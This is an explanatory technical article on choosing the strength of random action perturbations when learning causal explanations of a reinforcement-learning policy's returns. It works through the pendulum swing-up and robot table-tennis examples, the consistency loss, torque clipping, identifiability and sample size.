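# How strongly to perturb a reinforcement-learning policy when learning what causes its returns

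## Perturbing a policy's actions to learn what causes its returns

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, that repeatedly observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase the total reward. The policy is often a neural network with many parameters, and inspecting them does not explain why the policy does well in one situation and badly in another. An analyst can investigate this by repeatedly adding small random disturbances to the policy's actions and learning which disturbances and which situations change the total reward. The analyst must choose how large to make the disturbances, and the resulting explanation depends on that choice.

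The pendulum swing-up task, a standard test problem, makes the terms concrete. In the version on the Farama Foundation's *Pendulum* page, a pendulum starts at a random angle with a small random velocity. At each of 200 steps the policy reads the position of the pendulum's free end and its angular velocity, and outputs a torque between −2 and 2 newton metres. That is too weak to lift the pendulum straight up from the bottom, so a good policy swings it back and forth to build momentum, then balances it at the top. The reward at each step is

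$$r = -(\theta^2 + 0.1\,\dot\theta^2 + 0.001\,a^2),$$

where θ is the angle away from upright, $\dot\theta$ the angular velocity and $a$ the torque. The best possible reward is zero, for a pendulum standing upright and still with no torque. One run of 200 steps is an episode. The return is the total reward collected over an episode, or over a stated part of it. A pendulum that hangs motionless at the bottom loses about 9.9 per step, which comes to nearly 2,000 over the whole episode.

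### Why recorded episodes mislead

Suppose a trained policy gets the pendulum upright in most episodes but does poorly in some. The easiest way to look for the cause is to record a few thousand episodes and compare the good ones with the bad. The bad ones might show large torques late in the episode, but this correlation doesn't establish that large torques lower the return. The pendulum may have toppled first, causing both the low return and the large torque, which the policy outputs to bring the pendulum back up. In that case, a smaller torque at that moment would make the return worse.

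*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which recordings can't show what an agent's choices depend on. An agent collects a pill at the end of one arm of a T-shaped maze. In the standard mazes, the type of floor, sand or grass, always matches the side the pill is on. Agent A trained only on those mazes, and agent B trained on every combination of floor and side. When the pill was on the left in a standard maze, both agents went left with probability 0.996. No number of recordings from these mazes could have distinguished them, because the floor always matched the pill's side. The researchers then placed the pill at random without changing the floor. Agent B still went to a left-hand pill with probability 0.996, but agent A did so with probability 0.536, close to chance, because its choice depended on the floor.

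In that maze the designers planted the misleading correlation. A policy can also produce one by its own habits, which *Breaking Habits* (2025) terms policy confounding. If a policy always has the key by the time it reaches a certain location, then being at that location looks as good as having the key. Formally, a simplified description Φ of the state is confounded by a policy π if, for some state $s$ and action $a$,

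$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)), a).$$

The left side is the reward after observing the description in states that the policy visits, and the right side is the reward after setting the description by intervention, which includes every state that fits it, whether or not the policy visits that state. *Breaking Habits* is about what a learning agent infers from its own experience, but an analyst studying recorded episodes works from the same skewed sample.

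In a second maze from Déletang and colleagues, pushing the agent off its path exposed such a habit. The agent sees a cue at the start of a wide corridor and must turn the correct way at the far end. An agent with internal memory and an agent without any both turned correctly with probabilities of 0.977 or more. The one without memory stayed close to the wall on the correct side, so its position stored the cue. When the researchers pushed each agent to the opposite wall partway along, the agent with memory still reached the correct end with probability 0.996, while the one without memory did so with probability 0.107 for one cue and 0.004 for the other.

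### Fixing a variable and shifting it

To say exactly what an intervention does, one needs a structural causal model: a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. For the pendulum, with $S_t$ the state at step $t$, $A_t$ the action and $R_{t+1}$ the reward that follows, the equations are

$$A_t := \pi(S_t, U_t), \qquad S_{t+1} := f(S_t, A_t), \qquad R_{t+1} := r(S_t, A_t).$$

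The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, not the reverse. The function $f$ describes the physics of the pendulum, and $U_t$ is any randomness in the policy's choice of action. $U_t$ and the random starting angle and velocity make up the exogenous noise, which is the variation that the experimenter does not set.

An intervention replaces one or more of these equations. The textbook kind fixes a variable: it deletes the equation for $A_t$ and writes $A_t := 0.5$ in its place, so that the torque at step $t$ is 0.5 whatever the pendulum is doing. A shift intervention keeps the equation and adds a constant to it:

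$$A_t := \pi(S_t, U_t) + \delta A_t.$$

Shifting a policy's torque by 0.5 changes it from 1.2 to 1.7 in one episode and from −0.8 to −0.3 in another, so the torque still responds to the state.

The difference matters most when an experimenter intervenes on many variables at once. Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve (2023), in *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*, point out that interventions that fix variables can mask one another, and that this becomes more likely as the number of variables grows. Their example is the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to X_4$. Suppose each variable equals the one before it plus noise. If the experimenter fixes the first three, the value chosen for $X_3$ affects $X_4$, but the values chosen for $X_1$ and $X_2$ do not. If the experimenter instead shifts the first three by $i_1$, $i_2$ and $i_3$, $X_4$ moves by $i_1 + i_2 + i_3$, so one run carries information about all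 three shifts.

Another reason to shift a policy's actions rather than fix them is that shifts preserve the policy's reactions, which are what the experiment is meant to study. If an experimenter fixed the torque at every step, an early torque would still move the pendulum, but the policy could not react to that movement. Shifts also suit continuous actions such as torque, because a small amount can always be added to them. This doesn't work for discrete actions, so *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) suggests perturbing the continuous parameters that govern the random choice among them.

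### From perturbed episodes to two variables

Nonlinear targeted causal reduction starts from a trained policy and does not train it further. At each step $t$, the experimenter draws an action perturbation $\delta A_t$ from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the intervention strength, and adds it to the policy's action $A_t$. The environment responds to the sum $A_t + \delta A_t$ with a reward and a new state, and the policy chooses its next action from that state. This repeats until the episode ends.

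A single perturbed episode is weak evidence of what the perturbations did, because its return also depends on where the pendulum started. The experimenter therefore replays the same sequence of perturbations in many episodes, with fresh exogenous noise each time. Kekić and colleagues drew 100,000 sequences for each pendulum policy and ran 100 episodes with each sequence, for a total of ten million episodes per policy. Returns vary within a group of 100 only because of the exogenous noise. Differences between the average returns of two groups come from the perturbations, plus leftover noise about a tenth as large as in a single episode. Simulation makes it practical to run this many episodes. The pendulum data took about 150 processor core-hours per policy, and the same number of episodes of their other task, simulated robot table tennis, took about 3,400.

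On the pendulum, they perturbed only the first 75 of the 200 steps and computed the return over steps 76 to 200, so every perturbation comes before the rewards it might affect. Otherwise, the torque term in the reward formula would have directly penalized some of the added torque.

All the states, actions and rewards of an episode together form the detailed causal model. For the pendulum, an angle, an angular velocity and a torque at each of 200 steps already make 600 numbers, before counting the rewards. The aim is to condense this into a model with two variables. One is the return, $Y$, which the experimenter defines in advance. The other is a single high-level cause, $Z$, which the method has to find. Two functions connect the detailed model with the simple one, and the method learns both:

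- The τ-map condenses the states and actions of an episode into one number, the value of $Z$.
- The ω-map condenses the sequence of action perturbations into one number, the size of the shift that the sequence amounts to at the level of $Z$.

The simple model is linear with Gaussian noise. Writing $i$ for a whole sequence of perturbations,

$$Z := W_1 + \omega(i), \qquad Y := \alpha Z + \beta + W_0,$$

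where $W_1$ and $W_0$ are independent Gaussian noise terms and α and β are numbers to be learned. The perturbations appear in the equation for $Z$ and nowhere else. This is a deliberate restriction: whatever they do to the return, the model has to account for it by way of $Z$. An analyst can then read the ω-map for the perturbations that raise or lower the return, and the τ-map for the features of an episode through which they do so.

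The two maps can differ, as the earlier chain shows. With $X_4$ as the target, the exact solution has a τ-map with weights (0, 0, 1) and an ω-map with weights (1, 1, 1). All influence on $X_4$ passes through $X_3$, so the τ-map needs only the value of $X_3$ to describe the state. The ω-map includes all three shifts because a shift to any of the variables reaches $X_4$.

A τ-map also differs from a forecast. Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve simulated a ball rolling with friction between two valleys separated by a hump. They added small random shifts to the ball's velocity and took as the target which valley it ended in. The best predictor of the ball's final position is its position a moment earlier, but that doesn't explain why it ended up in that valley. The learned maps put their weight on the period when the ball either clears the hump or falls back, because a push can still change the outcome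 then.

### The consistency loss

A good pair of maps makes two routes agree. On one route, the experimenter applies a sequence of perturbations to the real policy in its environment, records what happens, and condenses the record with the τ-map. On the other, the ω-map condenses the sequence first, and the simple model predicts what should follow. The consistency loss is the average mismatch between the two:

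$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P_I}\, D\big(\hat P_i \,\big\|\, Q_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

$\hat P_i$ is the joint distribution of the return $Y$ and the high-level cause $Z$ over repeated episodes with the sequence $i$, where the τ-map computes $Z$. $Q_{\omega(i)}$ is the joint distribution of the same two variables that the simple model predicts after its cause is shifted by $\omega(i)$. It depends on the simple model's parameters (α, β, and the means and sizes of the noise terms), which the method learns along with the two maps. $D$ measures how far the observed distribution is from the predicted one. $P_I$ is the distribution from which the experimenter draws the sequences, and $\mathbb{E}_{i \sim P_I}$ is the average over those draws.

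For $D$ the method uses a simplified Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another. The simplification is to treat the observed distribution as Gaussian, with the same means, variances and covariance as the data. For the return on its own, the measure is then

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\left[ \frac{(\hat m - m)^2}{s^2} + \frac{\hat s^2}{s^2} - \ln\frac{\hat s^2}{s^2} - 1 \right],$$

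with $\hat m$ and $\hat s$ the observed mean and standard deviation under a given sequence, and $m$ and $s$ the predicted ones. Some invented numbers give a feel for it. If the model predicts an average return of −30, the episodes average −25, and both standard deviations are 10, then $D$ is 0.125. If both standard deviations are 50, the same error of 5 gives a $D$ of 0.005, twenty-five times less. The loss counts errors relative to the noise around them, so an effect that is small beside the exogenous noise gives the learning procedure little to work with.

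Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve show that, with the exact divergence, the loss splits into two parts. The first compares the observed distribution of $Z$ with the predicted one. The second compares the observed relation between $Z$ and $Y$ with the simple model's straight line. No perturbation may alter that line, so the same line has to be used for every sequence. The three also show that the loss is at least as large as the mismatch in the return alone, so a model with a low loss must account for the changes in the return that the perturbations produce.

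The method averages over interventions, whereas earlier work on simplified causal models proposed taking the worst case. An average is easier to optimise and less affected by a single unusual sequence. However, the explanation fits best for the interventions the experimenter sampled most, and may fit poorly for others.

### Keeping the cause Gaussian and the maps readable

The linear version of the method, published in 2024, already had all of this, but both of its maps are weighted sums. A linear τ-map has one weight for each variable at each step. It can represent "a higher angle late in the episode goes with a lower return", but the pendulum's angle is zero at the top, and a single weight can't represent a return that falls as the pendulum leans to either side. Kekić and colleagues therefore let both maps be nonlinear, while keeping the simple model linear. They prove that for a certain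 class of systems an exact solution is still unique, apart from the scale and zero point of $Z$.

Flexible maps bring a problem of their own. Because the simplified $D$ looks only at means, variances and covariance, a sufficiently flexible τ-map can bend the distribution of $Z$ into several separate humps and still score well. Such a $Z$ is hard to interpret and may be an artefact of overfitting. The remedy is a penalty on departures from a Gaussian shape:

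$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P_I}\left[ \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left| F_i(x) - \Phi(x) \right| dx \right].$$

Here $F_i$ is the cumulative distribution function of $Z$ under the sequence $i$, after $Z$ is rescaled to mean zero and variance one, so $F_i(x)$ is the fraction of episodes in which the rescaled $Z$ falls below $x$. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and is unrelated to the state descriptions above. The integral is the area between the two curves, called the 1-Wasserstein distance, and is zero when the rescaled $Z$ is Gaussian. Training minimises the consistency loss plus this penalty times a fixed weight, which is 10 for the pendulum.

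A general neural network could serve as the τ-map, and in tests on artificial data it did, but then the analyst would have swapped one unreadable network for another. For the real tasks Kekić and colleagues built both maps from Gaussian kernels, smooth bumps that each respond to a narrow range of values:

$$\tau(X) = \sum_j \sum_t \sum_k w_{j,t,k} \exp\left( -\frac{(X_t^j - \mu_{j,k})^2}{2 b_j^2} \right).$$

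$X_t^j$ is the value of variable $j$ at step $t$. The bumps have fixed centres $\mu_{j,k}$, evenly spaced over the range of values in the data, and a fixed width $b_j$. Only the weights $w_{j,t,k}$ are learned. The pendulum maps use 128 bumps per variable and step. For the angle, which runs through a full circle, neighbouring centres are about 3 degrees apart and each bump's width (one standard deviation) is 22.5 degrees, so the map varies smoothly with the angle.

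One heat map per variable can show the result, with time on the horizontal axis, the variable's value on the vertical axis, and colour for the contribution to $Z$. An analyst can see that being near the top at step 60 counts in favour and being 90 degrees off counts against. The ω-map has the same form but shows perturbations instead of states and actions. For the pendulum it has only a torque panel, because only torque is perturbed.

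The map is easy to read because it adds up separate contributions, one for each variable at each step. But this means it has no terms for combinations of variables, so it can't directly represent that a high speed helps at the bottom of the swing and hurts at the top. It can pick up such a pattern only indirectly, when particular angles and speeds tend to occur at particular times.

### The setting left open

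The distribution $P_I$ is an input to the consistency loss and must be set from outside the procedure. With independent Gaussian perturbations of equal size at every step, its only adjustable parameter is σ. For a torque that ranges from −2 to 2, a σ of 0.01 would have little effect compared with the variation from random starts, while a σ of 5 would often overwhelm the policy's own actions.

σ can't be chosen by minimising the loss along with everything else. At σ = 0 there is only one distribution of $Y$ and $Z$ to match, and a linear Gaussian model can reproduce any means, variances and covariance. Every non-constant τ-map would then reach a consistency loss of exactly zero, including one that captured only the correlation between late torques and bad episodes. The loss is therefore lowest at σ = 0, where the experiment provides no information about causes. Kekić and colleagues instead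 set σ at the point where stronger perturbations begin to degrade the policy's performance significantly.

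## What the standard deviation of the perturbations measures

σ has the units of the action it perturbs. On the pendulum, a σ of 1 is a torque of 1 newton metre, half the most that the policy can apply. On a robot arm whose motors reach 100 newton metres, the same σ would hardly matter. To compare tasks, an analyst can rescale each action so that its allowed range, from $a_{\min}$ to $a_{\max}$, becomes −1 to 1. The strength is then

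$$\sigma_{\text{rel}} = \frac{2\sigma}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}},$$

which is 0.5 for a σ of 1 on the pendulum. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.policies* includes a function for this rescaling. Stable-Baselines3 is the software library with which Kekić and colleagues trained their policies.

Rescaling makes the numbers comparable, but the same number may still have different effects on different machines. With the pendulum's usual mass of 1 kilogram and length of 1 metre, the torque from gravity equals the motor's maximum torque when the pendulum leans about 24 degrees from upright, and is 2.5 times that maximum when the pendulum is horizontal. On a machine with a much stronger motor, a relative strength of 0.5 could cause violent movements.

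### Estimating the strength used on the pendulum

Kekić and colleagues mark their chosen σ with a star on a plot of average return against σ, but don't give its value in the text. The ω-map offers a way to estimate it. Their conference slides, *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain RL Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), plot this map for torque on an axis from −7.65 to 7.51. These odd limits look like the smallest and largest shifts in the data, because the method spaces its kernels between the minimum and maximum of each variable over all episodes.

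Each policy had 100,000 sequences of 75 shifts, or 7.5 million shifts. The largest of 7.5 million Gaussian draws usually lies about 5.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the smallest about as far below it. Dividing 7.65 and 7.51 by 5.2 gives 1.47 and 1.44, so σ was probably between 1.4 and 1.5 newton metres. This estimate is inferred from the axis of a plot and assumes that the axis spans every shift and that σ was the same at all 75 steps. If it is right, σ was about 0.7 of the torque limit, so the typical shift was far from small, although the paper describes the shifts as small.

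The notation could also mislead anyone trying to reproduce the experiment. Kekić and colleagues write the distribution of the shifts as $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_t)$ in the main text and as $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$ in the appendix, where they define σ as the standard deviation. A reader who took $\sigma_t$ for a variance would turn a value of 1.45 into a standard deviation of 1.2. The subscript also allows a different strength at each step, and on the pendulum the strength dropped to zero after the first 75 steps. In one of their tests on artificial data, they try variances from 0.1 to 10, so the standard deviation varies only tenfold, from 0.32 to 3.2.

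### One σ for eight muscles

When a policy controls several things at once, the analyst needs either one σ for all of them or a separate σ for each. The table tennis robot's action is a list of eight numbers, each a change in the desired pressure of one air-driven muscle. Kekić and colleagues plot the robot's returns against a single σ, which suggests that they used the same σ for all eight muscles.

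Equal shifts in pressure can move the racket by different amounts. Turning a joint near the base of an arm moves the racket further than turning a joint near the racket by the same angle. The muscles also work in pairs that pull a joint in opposite directions. Raising one pressure and lowering the other turns the joint, while raising both mainly stiffens it. Shifting the two pressures independently puts half of the variance into turning the joint and half into stiffening it, whether or not stiffness matters to the shot.

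An analyst could instead scale σ for each muscle to its pressure range, to how much the policy normally varies that pressure, or to how far the racket moves in response. This choice affects which muscle looks important. Suppose that a one-unit shift in pressure changes the return by 2 when applied to muscle A and by 1 when applied to muscle B. With a shared σ, A accounts for four times as much of the variance in the return as B does. If B's σ is three times A's, B accounts for more than twice as much as A, even though the effects per unit of pressure are the same. Anyone who claims that one muscle matters more than another therefore needs to specify the shifts being compared.

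### Shifts that cancel over time

σ describes the shift at one step, but the return depends on many steps. In a system that simply adds up its shifts, independent ones partly cancel. Their sum over $T$ steps has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{T}$. If the experimenter draws one shift and holds it for all $T$ steps, the sum has a standard deviation of $\sigma T$. Over 75 steps, that is 8.7σ for independent shifts and 75σ for a sustained one. If each shift has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, the figure is about 35σ. At any single step, all three experiments have the same σ.

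On the pendulum, a torque of 1 newton metre applied for one 0.05-second step changes the angular velocity by 0.15 radians per second. Ignoring gravity, the torque limit and the policy's corrections, 75 independent shifts with a σ of 1.45 newton metres would change the velocity by about 1.9 radians per second. A constant shift of 1.45 newton metres over the same 75 steps would change it by about 16, twice the simulator's speed limit.

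Whether a push adds energy to the real pendulum depends on which way the pendulum is moving, so a sustained shift isn't always the strongest kind. A small swing about the bottom takes about 32 steps, and a constant torque acts with the motion for half of that time and against it for the other half. Shifts that reverse in time with the swing would build up more energy at the same σ.

The physical strength of the perturbations also depends on how often the policy acts. If an experimenter halves the time step and leaves σ unchanged, there are twice as many independent shifts per second, each lasting half as long, so the spread in velocity they produce over one second falls by a factor of √2.

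The effect of σ also depends on what the action represents. The table tennis policy outputs changes in pressure, so its shifts accumulate in the pressure. The racket usually hits the ball between steps 90 and 100. If the policy made no correction, 90 independent shifts would by then leave each desired pressure off by about 9.5σ. If the policy output the desired pressure directly, the error would be only σ.

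Researchers have studied correlated action noise mainly as a way to help agents explore during training. They describe the correlation by a noise colour β, with noise power at frequency $f$ proportional to $1/f^{\beta}$. White noise (β = 0) is independent at every step, while red noise (β = 2) drifts slowly. *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarises two comparisons. Eberhard and colleagues found that pink noise (β = 1) worked best for off-policy algorithms, which can reuse experience from earlier policies. *Colored Noise in PPO* (2023) found that β = 0.5 worked best for on-policy algorithms, which learn from the current policy's own experience. Kekić and colleagues used an on-policy algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for both of their tasks.

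Even for exploration, the best type and scale of noise depend on the environment, according to earlier evidence cited in *Fade to... Red?* (2026). That paper varies the noise colour during training to make robot movements smoother.

These studies measured how well agents learned, so their best values of β may not be the best for finding causes. If the shifts at steps 10 and 11 are correlated so strongly that they are nearly always equal, an analyst can't tell from the data which of them changed the return, and the ω-map can't reliably divide the credit between them. Independent shifts make the effects of different steps easier to separate, but they rarely produce a long push in one direction. Kekić and colleagues allow either choice, since the distribution of perturbations can be independent Gaussian noise or can draw on knowledge of the task. An analyst who wants to know what a steady drift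 in a motor would do has good reason to use correlated shifts.

### The policy's own randomness

A policy trained with PPO already varies its actions. A neural network computes a mean action, and the policy samples an action from a Gaussian around that mean. In Stable-Baselines3, the standard deviation of this Gaussian, here called $s$, starts at 1 by default, and training adjusts it. The function that returns the trained policy's actions also samples them, unless the user turns on the "deterministic" option to get the mean instead.

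With the randomness on, the policy's own variation and the perturbation add up. Before any clipping, the torque differs from the mean action with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

If $s$ were still 1 after training, a σ of 0.3 would raise the total standard deviation only from 1 to 1.04, whereas a σ of 1.45 would raise it to 1.76. A perturbation that is substantial relative to the torque limit may therefore add little to the existing variation in the policy's actions.

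However, the experimenter can replay the perturbations but not the policy's random choices, which are part of the exogenous noise in the analysis. Switching off the policy's randomness makes the effects of a given σ easier to detect, but the explanation then applies to a policy that always takes its mean action. That is the right policy to study if people will use it that way. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) left the randomness on when they scored their trained policies. Kekić and colleagues describe adding shifts to "sampled actions", which suggests that they left it on too.

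Andrychowicz and colleagues trained policies for five simulated walking and hopping bodies, with actions scaled from −1 to 1. Performance was very sensitive to the value of $s$ at the start of training, and 0.5 worked best for four of the five bodies. The estimated σ for the pendulum is about 0.7 on that scale, so its perturbations were larger than the initial noise that worked best for most of those bodies.

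### When the torque reaches its limit

The pendulum's torque can't exceed 2 newton metres in either direction. PyTorch, another software library, has a version of the task whose code clips the torque to this limit before computing the motion and the reward. The Farama Foundation version appears to do the same, since its lowest possible reward, −16.27, includes the penalty for a torque of no more than 2 newton metres.

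If the policy chooses 1.5 and the shift is 1, the pendulum therefore receives 2, and the executed change is 0.5. In general it is

$$\Delta_t = \mathrm{clip}(A_t + \delta A_t,\, -2,\, 2) - A_t,$$

where "clip" replaces any value outside the limits with the nearest limit. Stable-Baselines3 already clips the policy's choice $A_t$ before returning it, so $A_t$ itself lies between −2 and 2. The following values come from the Gaussian distribution with a σ of 1.5:

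| Torque the policy chose | Shifts cut short | Average executed change | Standard deviation of executed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 0 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 28% | −0.21 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 50% | −0.60 | 0.87 |

At full torque, half of the shifts have no effect because the torque is clipped at the motor's limit. The rest weaken the torque, so the executed changes weaken the policy's strongest actions on average, even though the shifts average zero. A swing-up policy may need full torque for much of the swing, so this weakening could be a large part of what the perturbations do. A lower σ removes most of the clipping at moderate torques, but at full torque half of the shifts have no effect however small σ is.

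Clipping also means that the executed change is no longer a pure shift, because it depends on the policy's choice and therefore on the state. A shift of 4 or more fixes the torque at 2, whatever the policy chose. Fewer than 1% of shifts are that large in either direction when σ is 1.5, compared with 42% when σ is 5.

The clipping matters for the theory because the proof that an exact solution is unique assumes that every shift adds in full to its variable. That assumption would hold if the action were defined as the torque requested, $A_t + \delta A_t$, and the clipping were treated as part of the pendulum's physics. But the τ-map's torque axis in the slides runs only from −2 to 2, so its torque must be either the policy's choice before the shift or the executed torque after clipping, and neither always changes by the full shift. The ω-map must use the shifts as drawn, because its axis extends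 to about ±7.6 and no executed change can exceed 4. It can learn that a shift of 7 does no more than a shift of 5, but not that a shift of +1 does nothing when the policy already chooses a torque of +2, because the policy's choice is not among its inputs.

Some policies keep their actions within limits by passing them through the tanh function, a smooth S-shaped curve, instead of clipping them. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that this worked slightly better in training. If the shift is added before tanh is applied, every shift changes the action, but the change is smaller near the limits. With limits of ±1, a shift of 0.5 moves an action from 0 to 0.46, but from 0.96 only to 0.99.

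An analyst can measure the problem by recording the executed change alongside each shift. On the pendulum, when the policy chooses zero torque, doubling σ from 1.5 to 3 increases the standard deviation of the executed change by only 29%, from 1.26 to 1.63. Average return could therefore level off as σ grows because the motor has reached its limits, even if the policy copes no better with disturbances.

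## How strength determines what can be detected

A smaller σ disturbs the policy less, but it also shrinks the effects an analyst is looking for, while the variation from random starts stays as large as before. Kekić and colleagues write that their chosen strength provides "sufficient causal signal", without defining the phrase. A natural definition splits the variance of the return into two parts. If an experimenter draws sequences of perturbations $i$ at strength σ and runs many episodes with each, then

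$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid i]\big) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid i)\big].$$

The perturbations produce the first part, which is how much the average return differs between sequences. Exogenous noise produces the other, which is how much the return varies among episodes that share a sequence. The causal signal is the ratio of the two:

$$\kappa(\sigma) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid i]\big)}{\mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid i)\big]}.$$

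At κ = 1, the perturbations and the noise contribute equally to the variance of the return, and at κ = 0.01 the perturbations account for about 1% of it. If the return responds linearly, changing by $b_t$ for each unit of torque added at step $t$, then $\kappa = \sigma^2 \sum_t b_t^2 / s^2$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the return among episodes with the same perturbation sequence. Halving σ therefore cuts κ to a quarter.

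An analyst can fail to learn a cause for three reasons. The perturbations may have no effect on the average return, several explanations may fit even unlimited data equally well, or there may be too few episodes. Raising the perturbation strength σ helps mainly when there are too few episodes.

### Is there an effect?

If a policy fully corrects an early push before step 76, the push leaves the return over steps 76 to 200 unchanged. Running more episodes would only confirm that the effect is zero.

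An intervention's effects can also cancel out. In *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions*, Zhang, Squires and colleagues (2023) study interventions, such as shifts, that may change how a variable responds to its causes without cutting it off from them. In their example, $U_2$ equals $U_1$ plus noise. Raising $U_1$ by 1 also raises $U_2$ by 1, so $U_2 - U_1$ does not change, and someone who measured only this difference would conclude that the intervention did nothing. Zhang and colleagues have to assume that such cancellations don't occur. Effects on the pendulum's return could cancel in the same way because the return is the sum of 125 rewards. A torque that brings the pendulum upright sooner but leaves it moving too fast might gain reward at some steps and lose as much at others.

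Symmetry can make a shift's effects cancel across episodes. An early positive torque adds energy to a pendulum moving in the positive direction and takes energy from one moving the other way. If the policy treated left and right alike, shifts of +1 and −1 would give the same average return over random starts. A straight line fitted to the return would then be flat, even though the shift mattered in nearly every episode. The shift might still widen the spread of returns, but the simple model can't represent this because it predicts the same variance for every sequence.

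### Could unlimited data settle the explanation?

For the linear method, any σ above zero is enough. In their earlier paper, Kekić and colleagues assume a linear system with Gaussian noise in which the variables that make up the target do not influence the candidate causes. They prove that exactly one pair of maps reaches a consistency loss of zero, apart from scale, under either of two conditions on the shifts:

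- The shifts have a probability density that covers some neighbourhood of zero, however small.
- The experimenter uses the unperturbed system and at least as many distinct shift vectors as there are variables to shift, with no direction left untested.

If each run gave the exact distribution of outcomes, then in the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to X_4$, for example, it would be enough to run the system once without shifts and once with each of the first three variables shifted by 0.001. Such small shifts would work because two linear functions that agree in a small region agree everywhere.

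Nonlinear functions can agree near zero and differ elsewhere, so the nonlinear method has a stricter requirement. Proposition 4.1 of Kekić and colleagues applies to systems in which each candidate cause is the sum of a function of the other variables, noise, and the shift. It also requires $Z$ to affect the return and the noise density to have a Fourier transform that is never zero. Under these conditions, at most one pair of maps is exactly consistent for every possible vector of shifts, of any size, apart from changes to the scale and zero point of $Z$.

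The proof compares two candidate τ-maps. Let $d(u)$ be the difference between them, written as a function of the noise plus the shift, $u$. Both maps must account for the same average return under every shift $i$, so the difference must average to zero under every shift:

$$\int p(u - i)\, d(u)\, du = 0 \quad \text{for all } i,$$

where $p$ is the density of the noise. The integral is $d$ blurred by the noise. Taking Fourier transforms turns the blurring into a multiplication, so at every frequency the transform of $d$ times a non-zero number must equal zero. Therefore $d$ is zero everywhere and the two maps are the same.

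Proposition D.1 extends the result to the simplified divergence that the method minimises, provided the distribution of shifts has positive density everywhere. The extension works because the proof uses only averages, which the simplified divergence compares.

A Gaussian has positive density everywhere, whatever its σ, so with unlimited data a σ of 0.001 newton metres would satisfy these conditions as well as a σ of 1.45. Zhang and colleagues also assume enough data to know every distribution exactly. Their conditions require an intervention to change certain distributions, but not by any minimum amount. None of these theorems gives a reason to prefer one strength to another.

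Kekić and colleagues also consider experiments in which some region of shifts never occurs, such as when the experimenter rejects every shift above 2 newton metres. They conjecture that infinitely many solutions then reach a loss of zero (Conjecture D.2). Their argument starts with a function that is zero wherever the experimenter samples and non-zero elsewhere. Undoing the noise's blur on this function gives a term that, when added to the τ-map, changes the average of $Z$ only under shifts that never occur. This remains a conjecture because they do not prove that such terms can also leave the variances and covariances unchanged.

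When the noise is Gaussian, the sampled averages fully determine the τ-map, so the conjecture is too pessimistic about it. Gaussian blurring makes any function so smooth that if the result is zero throughout one region, it is zero everywhere. Two τ-maps that agree on all the sampled averages must therefore be the same map, a property statisticians call completeness. The construction does work on the averages for some other noise, such as the sharply peaked Laplace distribution. With either kind of noise, the data do not determine the ω-map's values for shifts that never occur.

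This uniqueness helps little in practice. Suppose two τ-maps differ by a regular ripple and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $v$. Blurring shrinks the ripple to 0.7% of its height if it repeats every $2v$, and to about three billionths if it repeats every $v$. The variances and covariances may rule out some ripples, but ruling them out from the averages would take an enormous amount of data.

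The pendulum doesn't meet the theorems' conditions. Its physics adds no noise after the random start, so the noise in its later states has no density. The experimenter also shifts only the torque, not the states.

A finite sample from a Gaussian does not cover every possible shift. At a σ of 1.45, about 3,900 of the 100,000 shifts at each step exceed 3 newton metres in either direction. At a σ of 0.5, a shift that large would probably not occur at all among the 7.5 million shifts. Even at 1.45, only about six shifts per step exceed 5.8 newton metres, although the torque axis of the ω-map extends to about 7.6. The outer quarter of the map on each side is therefore estimated from very few sequences and from smoothing between neighbouring kernels.

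### Are there enough episodes?

The precision of an estimate depends on σ in a simple way when the effect is linear. Suppose an experimenter shifts the torque at a single step in each of $N$ episodes, with a new shift each time:

$$Y_n = c + b\,\delta_n + \varepsilon_n.$$

Here $b$ is the effect to be estimated, $\delta_n$ is the shift in episode $n$, and $\varepsilon_n$ is exogenous noise with standard deviation $s$. The shifts average close to zero, so the error of the least-squares estimate is approximately

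$$\hat b - b = \frac{\sum_n \delta_n \varepsilon_n}{\sum_n \delta_n^2}.$$

The noise is independent of the shifts, so the numerator has variance $s^2 \sum_n \delta_n^2$. Dividing by the square of the denominator leaves $s^2 / \sum_n \delta_n^2$, and the sum of the squared shifts is close to $N\sigma^2$. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error, is therefore

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat b) = \frac{s}{\sigma \sqrt{N}}.$$

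Halving σ doubles the standard error, and returning it to its original value takes four times as many episodes. The same formula holds for each of 75 steps if the experimenter shifts all of them independently and estimates their effects together. The formula assumes that the effect is linear and $s$ is constant, but both assumptions can fail when σ is large.

The formula also implies that if one step contributes $\kappa_t = b_t^2\sigma^2/s^2$ to the causal signal, its effect is $\sqrt{N\kappa_t}$ standard errors from zero. If $\kappa_t$ is one millionth, it takes 16 million episodes for the effect to be four standard errors from zero.

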